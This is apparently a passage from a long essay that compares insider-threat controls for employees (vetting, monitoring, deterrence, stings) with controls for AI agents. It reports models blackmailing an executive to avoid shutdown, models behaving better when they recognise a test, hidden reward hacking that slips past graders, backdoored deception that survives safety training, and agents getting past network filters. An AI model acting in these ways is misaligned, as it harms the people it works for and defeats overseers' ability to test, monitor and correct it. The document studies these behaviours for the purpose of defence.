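Some detectors built for people would even discard the best evidence that copies of an AI are misbehaving. Google's system ignores an unusual access if several people with similar colleagues do much the same thing around the same time, since they probably share a business reason. This filter cut false alarms for some types of activity by a factor of more than 20. Kantchelian and colleagues say it is safe as long as corrupting several people is much harder than corrupting one, but that condition doesn't hold for copies of an AI. If each copy had its own account and the system treated it as an employee, the filter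 could remove most of the 9,000 alarms because so many copies were misbehaving in the same way.

Google's system can't currently monitor AI agents. It describes people by their meetings, code reviews and managers, and Kantchelian and colleagues say it is an open question how to describe an agent.

### What is easier and harder to watch in a model

A company can keep far more complete records of an agent than of an employee. It can save every instruction the agent receives, every document it reads and every command it issues. An employee can photograph a screen with her own phone or make a deal in the parking lot, but an agent that can act only through the company's tools leaves a record of each action. Labor law doesn't limit how closely a company may watch a model, and there is no staff morale to damage. But the logs may contain private information about customers and employees, which the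 company has to protect.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, which gives companies a record that no employer has for its staff. In the attack on Hugging Face, many agents wrote that what they were doing was outside their task, so a monitor that read their reasoning could have raised an alarm before the next command. But the text may leave out what led to an action, and it may become less informative as models change. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model's written reasoning had become less reliable to monitor. A company that monitors a model's reasoning therefore still has to monitor the model's actions.

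Investigators also have the advantage of being able to replay a model's actions. If an employee sends a customer list to a competitor, they can't recreate the same conditions to see whether she would do it again. With a model, they can start new copies with the same instructions and documents and run the case many times. They can also change one detail, such as removing an email that might have deceived the model. If a copy misbehaves once in 1,000 attempts on average, 3,000 replays have about a 95% chance of showing the misbehavior at least once. However, the replays have to imitate any outside websites or people involved, and a poor imitation could change the result.

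AI agents are harder to monitor than employees partly because they produce so much activity. If each of 10,000 copies takes one action every ten seconds, together they take about 86 million actions a day. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of these would raise about 86,000 false alerts a day. A program or another model has to sort the alerts before a person reads any, and its mistakes add to the detector's.

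AI agents also lack the familiar warning signs. ACFE reports that 84% of fraudsters showed at least one behavioral warning sign, but an agent doesn't have money troubles, hand in its notice or come to the office on Sundays. Unusual access is also a weaker clue, because an agent with a broad task may try several unexpected routes for innocent reasons. Investigators have far less experience with how misaligned models behave before causing harm than with how thieves behave before stealing.

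Agents can also do harm before an analyst has opened the alert, as one did at PocketOS, so the monitoring program must be able to pause an agent automatically. Suspending 109 employees would harm about 100 innocent people, some of whom might sue or leave, whereas pausing 109 of 10,000 copies of an agent would only delay some work. The company can therefore pause agents on much weaker evidence and investigate afterwards.

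## Vetting people before trusting them, and testing models

Vetting, which means checking a person's history and character, helps an organization decide whom to give access, while monitoring deals with people who already have it. According to Kelly (2025), in *[Fireside Chat] Control & Computer Security*, an employer with sensitive work wants to know whether applicants are competent and care about the mission, and whether they have a criminal record or a substance-abuse problem. Kelly is a retired FBI agent, and the government vetting he knows goes much further. Investigators sometimes look at an applicant's history back to their eighteenth birthday and knock on neighbors' doors. About four million people hold a US security clearance, which is official permission to see classified information.

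### What investigators look for

The criteria for a clearance are public. The Security Executive Agent, the official who sets clearance rules for the whole executive branch, issued them in the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017). The guidelines list 13 areas of concern, including allegiance, foreign contacts, debts, alcohol, drugs, crime and the misuse of computers.

Few of these areas are about disloyalty itself. An applicant with large debts or a brother in a hostile country may be loyal, but someone could use either to put pressure on her.

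One bad fact often doesn't disqualify an applicant. Officials weigh how serious it was, how long ago it happened, whether someone coerced the applicant and whether it is likely to happen again. For example, an employee who once stored a secret file on the wrong computer by accident and reported it promptly may keep his clearance. If he keeps doing it after his manager has warned him, he may lose it. Lying during the process is itself serious, because officials rely on applicants for much of their information.

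No agency may give a security clearance to an addict or to anyone who currently uses drugs unlawfully. For the most secret programs, an agency must also reject anyone who has spent a year or more in prison, been dishonorably discharged from the military or been formally found mentally incompetent, unless it grants a waiver.

The Security Executive Agent concedes there is "no positive test for allegiance", only negative signs such as support for sabotage or terrorism. Officials must resolve any doubt in favor of national security, which in practice means against the applicant. Vetting is more like an accusation than a spending limit is, because it singles people out. But an agency can refuse an applicant because of a risk she did nothing to create, even if it doesn't believe she would betray anyone.

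Vetting can also determine how strictly the other measures apply. An agency with limited concerns about someone can grant her clearance on condition that she accepts extra monitoring or narrower access. But according to the guidelines, no amount of oversight can replace the integrity of the person who holds the secrets. This claim is too strong for a refund clerk, because a payment limit caps what she can pay out whether or not she has integrity. It is more plausible for an intelligence analyst, who has to know the secrets to do her job and can carry them out in her head.

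### From occasional checks to continuous ones

US officials used to reinvestigate clearance holders every five to ten years, so an employee who got into debt soon after one check could go years before the next. DCSA, the agency that oversees cleared contractors, has since enrolled all Defense Department clearance holders in continuous vetting.

Under this system, computers search criminal, terrorism and financial databases and public records at any time while someone holds a clearance, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and Continuous Vetting*. When a search produces an alert, DCSA decides whether it is valid and worth pursuing. If it is, investigators gather the facts, and DCSA may help the employee deal with the problem or suspend or revoke the clearance. The FBI's Rap Back service also gives immediate notice of changes to a person's record, and DCSA (2026) began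 extending it to more contractors in February.

Contractors no longer go through the old reinvestigations. Under the policy that DCSA (2026) announced on 19 May, they instead submit an updated questionnaire every five years. Agencies also plan to extend continuous vetting to staff in low-risk jobs during fiscal year 2027, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR*.

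More frequent checks create more work. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) shows that the number of continuous-vetting cases waiting for investigators rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, a post on a job board for cleared workers, gives a rate of about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every hundred people enrolled, or four or five a year. An alert about a debt or an arrest is far from proof of espionage.

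Agencies often can't wait for the full investigation to finish. About 80% of new workers start on a preliminary decision, based on things like fingerprints and a clean application form, while the investigation continues. The Performance Accountability Council warns that this figure comes from incomplete data.

### Insiders who passed

Martin and Mercer report from past cases that most known insiders turned after they joined. Vetting may be part of the reason. If it rejects most applicants with bad intentions, the insiders whom investigators later catch will mostly be people who changed. The pattern shows that passing vetting is weak evidence about someone's conduct ten years later, but it doesn't show that vetting fails.

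Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and began selling secrets to the Soviet Union about three years later, so his first background check could not have uncovered his spying. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes how he then searched the FBI's database for his name to see whether anyone was investigating him, and avoided transfers that would have required a lie-detector test. He might have passed the test anyway, as Aldrich Ames did while spying for the Soviet Union inside the CIA.

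Ana Montes was the rarer kind of insider, already working for Cuban intelligence when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985. She became the agency's senior Cuba analyst, and Pistillo and colleagues note that her access included the identities of American covert agents. Her ties to Cuban intelligence were there to be found when she was hired, but the agency didn't discover them until 2001.

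### The belief that it happens only elsewhere

Bunn and Sagan, who study nuclear security, wrote their guide for managers of nuclear sites but also drew cases from spy agencies, armies, banks and casinos. They first warn against believing that serious insider threats exist only in other organizations. Casinos and diamond mines assume that some of their staff will steal. Organizations that see their staff as a carefully chosen elite tend to stress everyone's loyalty, and their managers can come to believe in it too completely.

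In June 1984 the Indian government attacked Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar. Officials suggested moving Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her compound. She refused, because she couldn't claim to be secular while removing guards of one religion. In October two of her Sikh guards, one of them a personal favorite, killed her. Bunn and Sagan conclude that leaders shouldn't overrule security staff for political reasons. That conclusion is a little too simple, because the proposal would have treated every Sikh guard as a suspect. US clearance rules also forbid discrimination by religion, so it is easier to be strict with measures that apply to everyone.

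Bunn and Sagan treat trust in background checks as a special case of the same mistake. Even a completely honest employee can be coerced into becoming an insider threat. In 2004, thieves in Northern Ireland kidnapped the families of two Northern Bank managers, because opening the vault required two, and forced the managers to help them steal £26 million. Background checks on the managers could not have predicted this.

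People may also fail to act on obvious warning signs, though managers assume that somebody will. Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, defended suicide bombers to colleagues and supervisors for years before he killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. Every formal evaluation he received was positive. Removing an officer took a lot of work, his specialty was in demand, and he was about to move to another base, where other supervisors would be responsible for him.

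Bunn and Sagan's remaining lessons concern the rest of the security system. Managers should expect conspiracies, remember that insiders know how the defenses work, and plan both for harm done without malice and for prevention to fail. They shouldn't rely on a single measure, assume that staff follow the rules, or neglect unhappy employees.

A collection of disasters can't show how often trust is misplaced, and Bunn and Sagan acknowledge that serious cases are relatively rare. Still, their advice is close to the employee precedent. They recommend measures against insider theft even where a manager believes all the employees are probably trustworthy.

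### A model's CV and references

Martin and Mercer concede that none of the usual checks on job applicants carries over directly to AI, but they suggest some analogies. The closest thing to a CV is a model card, in which a developer describes a model's purpose, intended users and test results. A model's origin is a little like an applicant's nationality. Its training data are a little like the people an applicant associates with, so corrupt data would be a bad sign.

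A deployer should read a model card as skeptically as a CV, since the company that wrote it usually wants to sell the model. Investigators can check an applicant's story with neighbors and former employers. For models, Martin and Mercer suggest that a body such as AISI might keep records of wrongdoing, much like criminal records. Such records could work better for models than for people. A careless engineer may have learned from his mistakes by his fourth job, but if a model has deleted databases at three companies, a fourth company that deploys the same version gets the same parameters.

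Evaluations, which are standard sets of tests, serve some of the same purposes as an interview. Developers use them to measure skills such as reasoning and coding, and researchers have built others to measure honesty and fairness. An interviewer can also question a model for as long as they like because models are, as Martin and Mercer put it, "endlessly patient".

Psychological assessment is harder to apply to models. In people, narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism are associated with a slightly higher risk of insider behavior. Research on the personalities of models has produced inconsistent results, partly because a model's behavior depends so much on its instructions. Martin and Mercer cite evidence that models with more training in following instructions tend to be easier to manipulate. A deployer that selects the most obedient model may therefore get one that also obeys the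 wrong people.

### Temptations that no one may stage for staff

The most direct way to find out whether someone would steal is to offer an opportunity and watch. The police do this in sting operations, but Kelly says it would be highly unusual to test whether a randomly chosen employee would hand over secrets. Investigators would normally need grounds for suspicion first. Otherwise they risk entrapment, which means inducing someone to do what they weren't otherwise disposed to do. Kelly notes that an AI model, unlike an employee, "doesn't have constitutional rights."

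The accepted exception is the fake phishing email, which a company sends to its own staff to see who clicks the link. Kelly admits he has fallen for one. He has never heard of anyone losing their job over it, and the usual consequence is a short training course.

Stings also require a lot of effort, since gaining a spy's confidence can take a long time. Buck Shlegeris, who interviewed Kelly and runs Redwood Research, points out that a developer can spread the effort of testing a model over the enormous amount of work the model does. He compares the model to an employee who lives for a million years, on whom an employer could justify spending a thousand person-years of stings.

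Staging 3,000 temptations, like running 3,000 replays, will probably expose a model that gives in once in 1,000 times, but a clean result doesn't rule out a lower rate. If 10,000 copies of the model then each meet one such temptation a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean about one harmful act daily. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 23,500, which Anthropic found for break-ins, would take about 70,000 clean tests.

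This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the work. Entrapment raises concerns about rights, which models don't have in law, but also about evidence. A sting that pushes hard enough may show only what almost anyone would do under that pressure, and tests of models have the same problem.

### Blackmail at an invented company

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. The researchers gave each model a harmless business goal and access to the company's email. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon, but nobody told it to use this information.

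Many models threatened to expose him. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In another scenario, models leaked confidential documents to a competitor. Telling the models not to do such things made the behavior less common but didn't end it.

Anthropic's researchers said they knew of no such case in real use. They had deliberately left the models few options other than failure or harm. They had also placed the affair and the shutdown close together among a few emails, which may have suggested that the models should connect the two.

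Outside researchers have raised broader objections to this kind of work. Summerfield and colleagues, in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), compare research on scheming AI with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They argue that researchers in both fields relied too much on striking anecdotes and too readily attributed human traits to their subjects.

These are good reasons not to treat 96% as an estimate of how often a deployed model will blackmail anyone. An employee would almost never learn of her own dismissal and her boss's affair from the same few emails. But vetting can be useful without such an estimate. A bank that learned an applicant had blackmailed a previous manager would still worry, even if the circumstances had been unusual. The study showed that models from competing companies could all do this without being asked, which their ordinary helpfulness gave little reason to expect.

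Anthropic reported in the same year that a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost never behaved this way in these scenarios. Training may have removed the tendency, or the model may have become better at recognizing a scenario as a test.

### When a model recognizes the test

In Anthropic's study, researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in a test. This suggests that tests can make a model look safer than it is, though it doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference, because the runs may have differed in other ways.

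Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 90% of tests, the developer will see misconduct in only

10% × 10% = 1%

of them, a tenth of the true rate. If it recognizes every test, the developer will see none at all, and running a million more won't help.

Test recognition became more visible in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic, the model said it might be in a test in about 13% of its conversations with an automated auditor. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more in some cases, so its good scores seem to have depended partly on noticing the tests. The 13% figure is also only a lower bound on recognition, because a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

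Human organizations have the same trouble with tests that people know about in advance. A security contractor at the Y-12 nuclear site in Tennessee scored "outstanding" in mock attacks and collected $2.2 million in bonuses. Bunn and Sagan report that managers had told the guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the attackers would target. Several participants said that guards had also disabled the sensors that would have recorded them as shot. A developer can spoil its own evaluation without cheating, for instance if descriptions of the test scenarios end up in the model's training data.

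One remedy is to build tests out of real work. A deployer could take a day's real invoices and add one forged message offering the agent a way to hide a payment, with software that would block the payment. The agent would have few clues that it was being tested, because nearly everything it saw would be genuine. Few employers could routinely do this to randomly chosen staff, for the reasons Kelly gives.

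A model may also mistake reality for a test. AISI couldn't rule this out for the agent that pressured the open-source maintainer. An agent that behaves badly only when it thinks it is being tested can still do harm if it is wrong.

### New tasks and new versions

In one respect, past conduct is a better guide to a model's behavior than to a person's. A person's conduct can change after a divorce, mounting debts or a falling-out with a manager, but a model's parameters don't change from day to day. If a deployer gives the model the same kind of task with the same instructions and tools, last month's results should still apply.

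A track record becomes a less reliable guide when the task changes. An employer that promotes an honest cashier to branch manager can draw on long experience of how people behave when they gain responsibility. Employers have no such experience with models, and Martin and Mercer note that there is no comparable body of research on model psychology. A model that has handled invoices well for a year may never have seen a document that could embarrass an executive. If so, its clean record is little evidence of what it would do with one.

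An update can further weaken the record as evidence, because it may change the model's parameters. A new version may keep the old name and behave almost identically on familiar work, yet respond differently to a rare opportunity to misbehave. Martin and Mercer warn that risks can develop if an upgrade doesn't get the same scrutiny as the original model. Changes to the model's instructions also matter, even if the parameters stay the same.

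Continuous vetting offers a reasonable pattern for dealing with this. Pistillo and colleagues recommend continuing to validate a model's reliability after the government acquires it, and defining which behaviors would make a model lose its access. A deployer could repeat its staged temptations whenever the version, the instructions or the tools change. Many of these tests can run overnight, while DCSA's investigations for top-secret clearances take about 60 days. Until the results are in, the new version can work on a preliminary decision, as most new federal employees do, with access only to things whose misuse the deployer could tolerate.

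## Deterrence, fair treatment and dismissal, and their replacement by training

Most employees could do some harm with the access their jobs require, but most never try. Some are honest, some don't want to hurt their colleagues, and some fear losing their salary, reputation and pension if they are caught. Organizations rely heavily on these motives, and a model may have none of them.

### What an employee has to lose

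Deterrence means discouraging misconduct by making detection and punishment likely. Martin and Mercer say it should discourage people with bad intentions from applying for jobs, and make employees who are considering misconduct feel vulnerable to detection. Some organizations run publicity campaigns for this purpose.

Suppose a cashier could steal $20,000, and the bank has a 10% chance of catching her. If it does, she will lose her job, her pension and her good name, which are worth $400,000 to her. Her expected loss is

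0.1 × $400,000 = $40,000.

That is twice what she would gain, so stealing is not worth the risk even though she would probably get away with it. Few people do this calculation, but it shows how a bank can deter thefts that it would usually fail to detect.

Now suppose she has accepted a job elsewhere. The bank can no longer threaten to dismiss her, so getting caught would cost her perhaps $150,000. Her expected loss falls to

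0.1 × $150,000 = $15,000,

which is less than she would gain. To deter her again, the bank would have to raise its chance of catching her above about 13%. This is one reason to watch departing employees more closely.

Departures do come up often in real cases. Gardner and colleagues counted the sources of stress in the incidents they collected and found dismissal in 375 and resignation in 245. The next most common, a change of position within the organization, appeared in only 55. These figures don't show how dangerous a typical departing employee is, because the collection leaves out everyone who resigned and did nothing wrong.

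Employees who leave may also have a grievance. In one of Gardner and colleagues' cases, an organization dismissed its director of information technology but left his administrator account open. About a month later, he took revenge by using the account to delete roughly 1,000 files from the organization's web server.

In another, a systems administrator at a messaging company found a security flaw in its email service and told his managers, who did nothing. He eventually resigned. Six months later, he used an account that the company hadn't closed to tell 5,600 of its customers about the flaw. His emails crashed the company's servers and ruined its reputation, and it soon went out of business. The company could have prevented this by closing the account, or perhaps by fixing the flaw when he reported it.

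### Giving staff reasons to be loyal

Gardner and colleagues recommend that organizations reduce grievances as well as punish misconduct. They use the term "positive incentives" for measures that make employees want to act in the organization's interest. An organization can give people work that suits their strengths, pay them in line with the rest of the industry, explain how it decides on rewards, and help them through personal difficulties. It can also help colleagues get to know one another through team building and job rotation.

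Gardner and colleagues think what matters most is whether employees believe the organization values them and treats them fairly. Their evidence is thin, because it consists of three researchers' ratings of three cases in which disgruntled insiders did deliberate harm. All three insiders felt unsupported by their organization, but only two had lost interest in their work. Only one was on bad terms with colleagues, and the other two got on fairly well with the people around them while betraying their employer and their country.

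The researchers also surveyed members of a group of insider-risk specialists and received 23 responses. Organizations that seemed more supportive had less misconduct on their computer systems, and the relationship was statistically significant. But if the same person rated both support and misconduct, someone with a low opinion of their employer may have rated it badly on both. Misconduct could also make an organization less supportive of its staff.

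Still, the recommendation is reasonable, since most of these measures are worth taking anyway. Fair treatment may also make the other controls easier to accept. Gardner and colleagues advise investigators to look for evidence of innocence as well as guilt, which matters a great deal when most alarms are false.

### When control makes people less willing

*The Hidden Costs of Control* (Kosfeld and Falk, 2006) reports an experiment on whether people do less for someone who chooses to control them. Each pair of participants had a principal, representing an employer, and an agent, representing a worker. The agent started with 120 points and could give some to the principal, who received two points for each point given. Before the agent decided, the principal could either set a minimum or leave the choice free. An agent who cared only about money would give the minimum if there was one and nothing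 otherwise.

Many agents gave more than they had to, but most gave less when the principal imposed a minimum. When the principal could require at least 5 points, agents gave an average of about 12 if the principal did so and 25 if not. With a possible minimum of 10, the averages were about 17.5 and 23. Imposing a minimum of 20 no longer reduced what the principal received, because even a resentful agent had to give 20. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust.

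The effect seems to be real but smaller than this experiment suggested. In *Hidden costs of control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011) repeated the versions with the two lower minimums four times, with 476 participants in all. They largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but the costs were usually too small to cancel out the benefit of the minimum.

Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also asked participants how motivated they would be in imaginary workplaces, and got answers much like those in the original research. They then ran the game with another 228 people who received a flat fee whatever they chose. This time, the hidden costs of control clearly outweighed the benefits. People may therefore resent control less when their own money is at stake than they say they would, which is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask staff how they would react to a new security rule.

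The result also depends on how the control is introduced. In a later version of the game, the two players could first reach an informal agreement, and the hidden cost disappeared when the minimum applied to both of them. A bank that requires a second signature from everyone, including the branch manager, is closer to this version than to the original, in which the principal decided whether to control a particular agent. A spending limit also differs from a minimum contribution because it restricts harm rather than demanding effort.

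### Monitoring, morale and the staff who welcome it

Research on real workplaces gives little support to the idea that monitoring makes people work better. In *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined results from 70 independent samples. The correlation between monitoring and performance was practically zero (−0.01), though they had expected monitoring to improve performance. Monitored employees were slightly less satisfied with their jobs (−0.10) and slightly more stressed (0.11). They also showed slightly more counterproductive behavior (0.09), such as wasting the organization's resources or humiliating colleagues.

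These effects are small. Monitoring accounts for only about 1% of the differences in stress, which is the square of the correlation between the two. The correlation between monitoring and misconduct is hard to interpret, because employers may monitor more where people already behave badly. Siegel and colleagues found signs that performance targets and feedback worsen the effects of monitoring on stress and satisfaction.

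*A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022) reached similar conclusions from 94 samples with 23,461 workers. It found no evidence that monitoring improved performance and some evidence that it increased stress, but workers had better attitudes when the monitoring was open and less invasive. The two analyses probably share many studies, so they shouldn't count as independent findings. In 2025, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed 122 studies. According to HR Dive, it also found that the effects often depend on how open employers are about what they collect.

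Much of this research concerns monitoring meant to make people work harder. A company logs who opens its customer database for security, so a zero effect on performance doesn't count against the log. The findings on stress are more relevant, because an unhappy employee may be a greater risk. HCAMag's *Is it worth it?* describes a report in which monitored workers took shortcuts and looked for ways to avoid surveillance. Staff also take shortcuts around security rules they find tiresome, for instance by using one password for everything.

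Some employees welcome monitoring, depending on their job. Monitoring can catch a mistake before it does harm and protect employees if someone accuses them of misconduct. For example, if drugs go missing from a hospital cupboard, a nurse may be glad that a log shows who opened it and when. Employees who leave a company tend to name burdensome security as a secondary reason. Monitoring therefore need not drive staff away, especially if the organization explains its purpose and applies the rules to everyone.

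### A worker without a career

A model cannot lose a pension or be sent to prison. Martin and Mercer say it is unclear whether an AI system could be meaningfully accountable for its actions, and that there is no agreement on who should be accountable instead. In their version of deterrence for AI insiders, an organization would therefore try to convince hostile states and criminals, rather than the model, that it will detect and expose any attempt to plant or manipulate a model.

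Deterrence can also work on the people who build and deploy models. A developer that could lose customers or face a lawsuit after a break-in has a reason to test its models properly, and a manager who might lose her job has a reason not to give an agent more access than it needs. These threats make people guard the model more carefully, but they don't deter the model itself from misbehaving.

An operator could write a threat or a promise into a model's instructions, but it is unclear whether either would influence the model as it would a person. Wording does affect what models do. Martin and Mercer report that flattery and politeness can improve a model's answers, and they suggest that telling a model it is a happy, loyal employee might make it more trustworthy, though they don't test this. If it works, it would be because the model learned from human writing how such employees behave, and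 instructions that describe the model as a resentful suspect might then make it less trustworthy.

Threatening to withdraw a model from use could also backfire. In Anthropic's simulated companies, many models blackmailed an executive who planned to shut them down.

The lack of human motives also has advantages. Measures that reduce disgruntlement address a problem that a model may not have. Martin and Mercer note that AI systems don't complain about their work-life balance or take out grievances on their managers. A model also can't fall into debt and has no need to consider what a rival would pay.

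### When the employer makes the worker

An employer can choose among applicants and influence the person it hires through pay, training courses and good management, but it can do little to change her character. An AI developer shapes the model's character directly by choosing which behavior to reward in training. If training rewards honesty and respect for limits, the model may become honest and respectful of limits without being paid or threatened.

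On one reading, this makes the comparison with employees too pessimistic. An employer guards against motives that it didn't create and can't remove, whereas a developer needn't give its model any greed or ambition. Quintin Pope similarly compares training to childrearing, in which parents try to raise a decent person and don't plan around a future betrayal. Some IT practitioners go further and regard an AI system as an ordinary tool, easier to control than a human administrator.

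The other reading is that training is inexact and its results are hard to verify. The developer rewards answers that score well, which aren't always the answers it wants. Martin and Mercer give the example of training models to be helpful, honest and harmless, which tends to push them too far toward pleasing the customer. They also point out that poorly paid temporary workers, whose own values are largely unknown, do much of this work.

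A harmful disposition may also survive further training. Martin and Mercer cite an experiment in which researchers trained models to misbehave covertly, for instance after a certain date. Later safety training didn't reliably remove the deception, so developers can't assume that it removes harmful behavior a model already has. Because the researchers instilled the behavior on purpose, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces anything similar.

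The first reading is right that developers have more influence over their models than employers have over their staff, but developers may still not know what their training has done. A developer that had completely removed a harmful tendency might see the same test scores as one that had only taught its model to hide it.

Most organizations that use models also don't train them. A hotel that rents an agent from a developer can change the agent's instructions and permissions, but it usually can't retrain it. For the hotel, the agent is more like a worker from an employment agency, and the developer gives a favorable account of how it was trained.

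### How penalties can teach concealment

Training, like deterrence, can penalize only the misconduct that is detected. Suppose a developer trains an agent on programming tasks worth up to 10 points each. Some are too hard for the agent, so honest work earns 6 points on average. The agent can also cheat by altering the tests that grade its program, which earns 10 points if the grader misses the cheating and none if the grader catches it. The grader catches 90% of obvious cheating but only 20% of well-hidden cheating.

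| Behavior | Average score |
|---|---|
| Honest work | 6 |
| Obvious cheating | 10 × 0.1 = 1 |
| Hidden cheating | 10 × 0.8 = 8 |

Training makes high-scoring behavior more common. If the agent ever tries a kind of cheating that the grader tends to miss, training may strengthen it, while obvious cheating dies out. The developer would see detected cheating fall and might conclude that the agent had become honest. All of this can happen without the agent planning it.

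A heavier penalty can help. If the developer also subtracts *P* points whenever the grader catches the agent cheating, hidden cheating earns

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × *P*

on average, which is less than the 6 points for honest work once *P* is more than 10. A better grader would help too. Without the extra penalty, it would have to catch more than 40% of hidden cheating to make honest work the better choice. But if there is a kind of cheating that the grader never catches, no penalty will discourage it.

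The developer can also increase the reward for honest work. If it replaced the impossible tasks so that honest work earned 9 points, it would be better rewarded than hidden cheating, even with the original grader. The developer could also give the agent credit for reporting that a task is impossible. This is the nearest equivalent to fair treatment at work. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had impossible tasks, and an employee with an impossible sales target may likewise invent customers.

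Human organizations make a similar mistake when they punish people for admitting errors. If a hotel docks a clerk's pay each time he reports a mistyped invoice, he will probably report fewer of them, and the manager may think he has become more careful. To avoid being misled in this way, a developer can keep some checks out of training and use them only on the finished model. If the model does well on those checks, it is then less likely to be because it learned to get past them.

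### Explaining oversight to the model

Anthropic also tries to give its models reasons. In January 2026 it published the constitution it uses in training Claude, which describes the character and priorities it wants Claude to have. Anthropic explains in the constitution that its training methods are imperfect, so a version of Claude could have mistaken beliefs or bad values without knowing it. People therefore need to be able to notice and correct such faults. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight during the current period of AI development, but allows it to disagree openly and to refuse to take part in something it considers wrong.

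In its constitution, Anthropic compares Claude to an employee but acknowledges that the comparison has limits, since Claude isn't paid, can't quit as a person can and hasn't consented to its work the way an employee does.

The explanation resembles what a good manager might tell a new cashier about why a second signature is required. Research on open monitoring suggests that explaining a rule to people may reduce their resentment. With a model, the hope is that learning the reasons will help it behave sensibly in situations that its training didn't cover, where a bare rule might not clearly apply. It is hard to tell whether this has worked by asking the model, because Claude could write an excellent essay on why oversight matters without accepting the reasons it gives, just as a corrupt treasurer could explain why hotels need accountants.

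### Dismissing a person and withdrawing a model

If one of a company's 100 programmers repeatedly puts dangerous code into its product, the company can dismiss him and lose 1% of its programmers. Dismissing him also warns the others and stops him from studying the company's defenses any further. An insider who has to worry about losing his job can't keep trying ways around a control until one works.

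Suppose instead that the company uses 100 copies of a model and one of them does the same thing. If the fault lies in the shared parameters, stopping that copy achieves very little, and the company has to restrict or replace all 100. The other copies also don't learn from the example unless someone tells them about it or retrains the model.

The company has some choices it wouldn't have with a person. It can go back to an earlier version of the model, take away its access to certain tools, or ask the developer to retrain it. A retrained model needs testing again, though. If the company has already let its programmers go, it may have nobody to do the work in the meantime.

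This dependence could make managers slow to act. The US Army kept the psychiatrist Nidal Hasan, despite the warning signs, partly because his specialty was in demand. A company whose billing, customer service and software all depend on one model would have a much stronger reason to explain away a warning sign. The company can reduce the temptation by keeping another model ready and deciding in advance what evidence would make it switch.

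OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in September 2026. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents that summer in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites.

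An employer would rarely suspend a whole department because one employee had broken a rule about internet use. With models, the broader response makes sense because other copies may share whatever led the agent past the filter. But the pause also interrupted research and testing unrelated to the incident.

Later that month, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) described a less disruptive withdrawal. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, but dropped the plan because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. No customer had yet built a business on the model, so the decision was closer to rejecting an applicant than to dismissing an employee. If the same fault had been found a year after release, thousands of companies might have had to change how they worked.

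OpenAI had also paused some of its training for two weeks in August, after the attack on Hugging Face, and had delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. The agent got past the filter about three weeks after that run began. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. A bank that dismisses a dishonest cashier never has to take her back, so it doesn't have to meet a similar condition.

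## Whether guarding someone presumes that they are hostile

Most security measures apply to people and models that haven't done anything wrong. OpenAI's pause of work on its most capable models was an exception, because it came after an agent had already got past a filter. The objection to guarding models applies to the measures taken before any wrongdoing, since guarding a model against deliberate harm seems to assume a hostility that nobody has shown. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what an organization has to believe before it adds a guard.

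### Three attitudes behind the same locked door

An organization might lock a door because it believes a particular person is hostile, because it thinks someone in that role might be, or because it designs its defenses as if someone is. Nobody can tell from the lock alone which reason it had.

The FBI believed that Robert Hanssen was a spy before it arrested him. Buck Shlegeris, in his conversation with the retired FBI agent Kelly, recalls that the bureau first moved Hanssen to a job without access to sensitive information. This measure targeted Hanssen alone and would have been unjust if he had been loyal, so an organization needs evidence about the person before it takes such a step.

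A bank that requires every cashier to get a second signature neither has nor needs evidence that any of them is hostile. It assumes only that a cashier might steal, be gullible or make a mistake. Some employers with very sensitive work tell their staff that security procedures don't reflect any individual's trustworthiness, which seems to help people accept the procedures.

The way the US government protects its secrets suggests that guarding people doesn't presume they are hostile. According to Kelly, the protections increase with the damage a leak would do. The people with access to the most damaging secrets have passed the strictest vetting and also work under the strictest rules. Kelly couldn't take his phone into the office, and he went in every working day of the COVID pandemic because he couldn't do the job from home. If such restrictions were a sign of distrust, the government would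 most distrust the people it had vetted most thoroughly.

Doubts about a worker may also have nothing to do with loyalty. An employer may require a second signature only because it doubts the worker's competence. Martin and Mercer use a model that divides trustworthiness into benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. They think the last three carry over to AI systems reasonably well, while benign intentions are less clear-cut. A developer can therefore have good reasons to doubt a model without knowing whether it has intentions at all.

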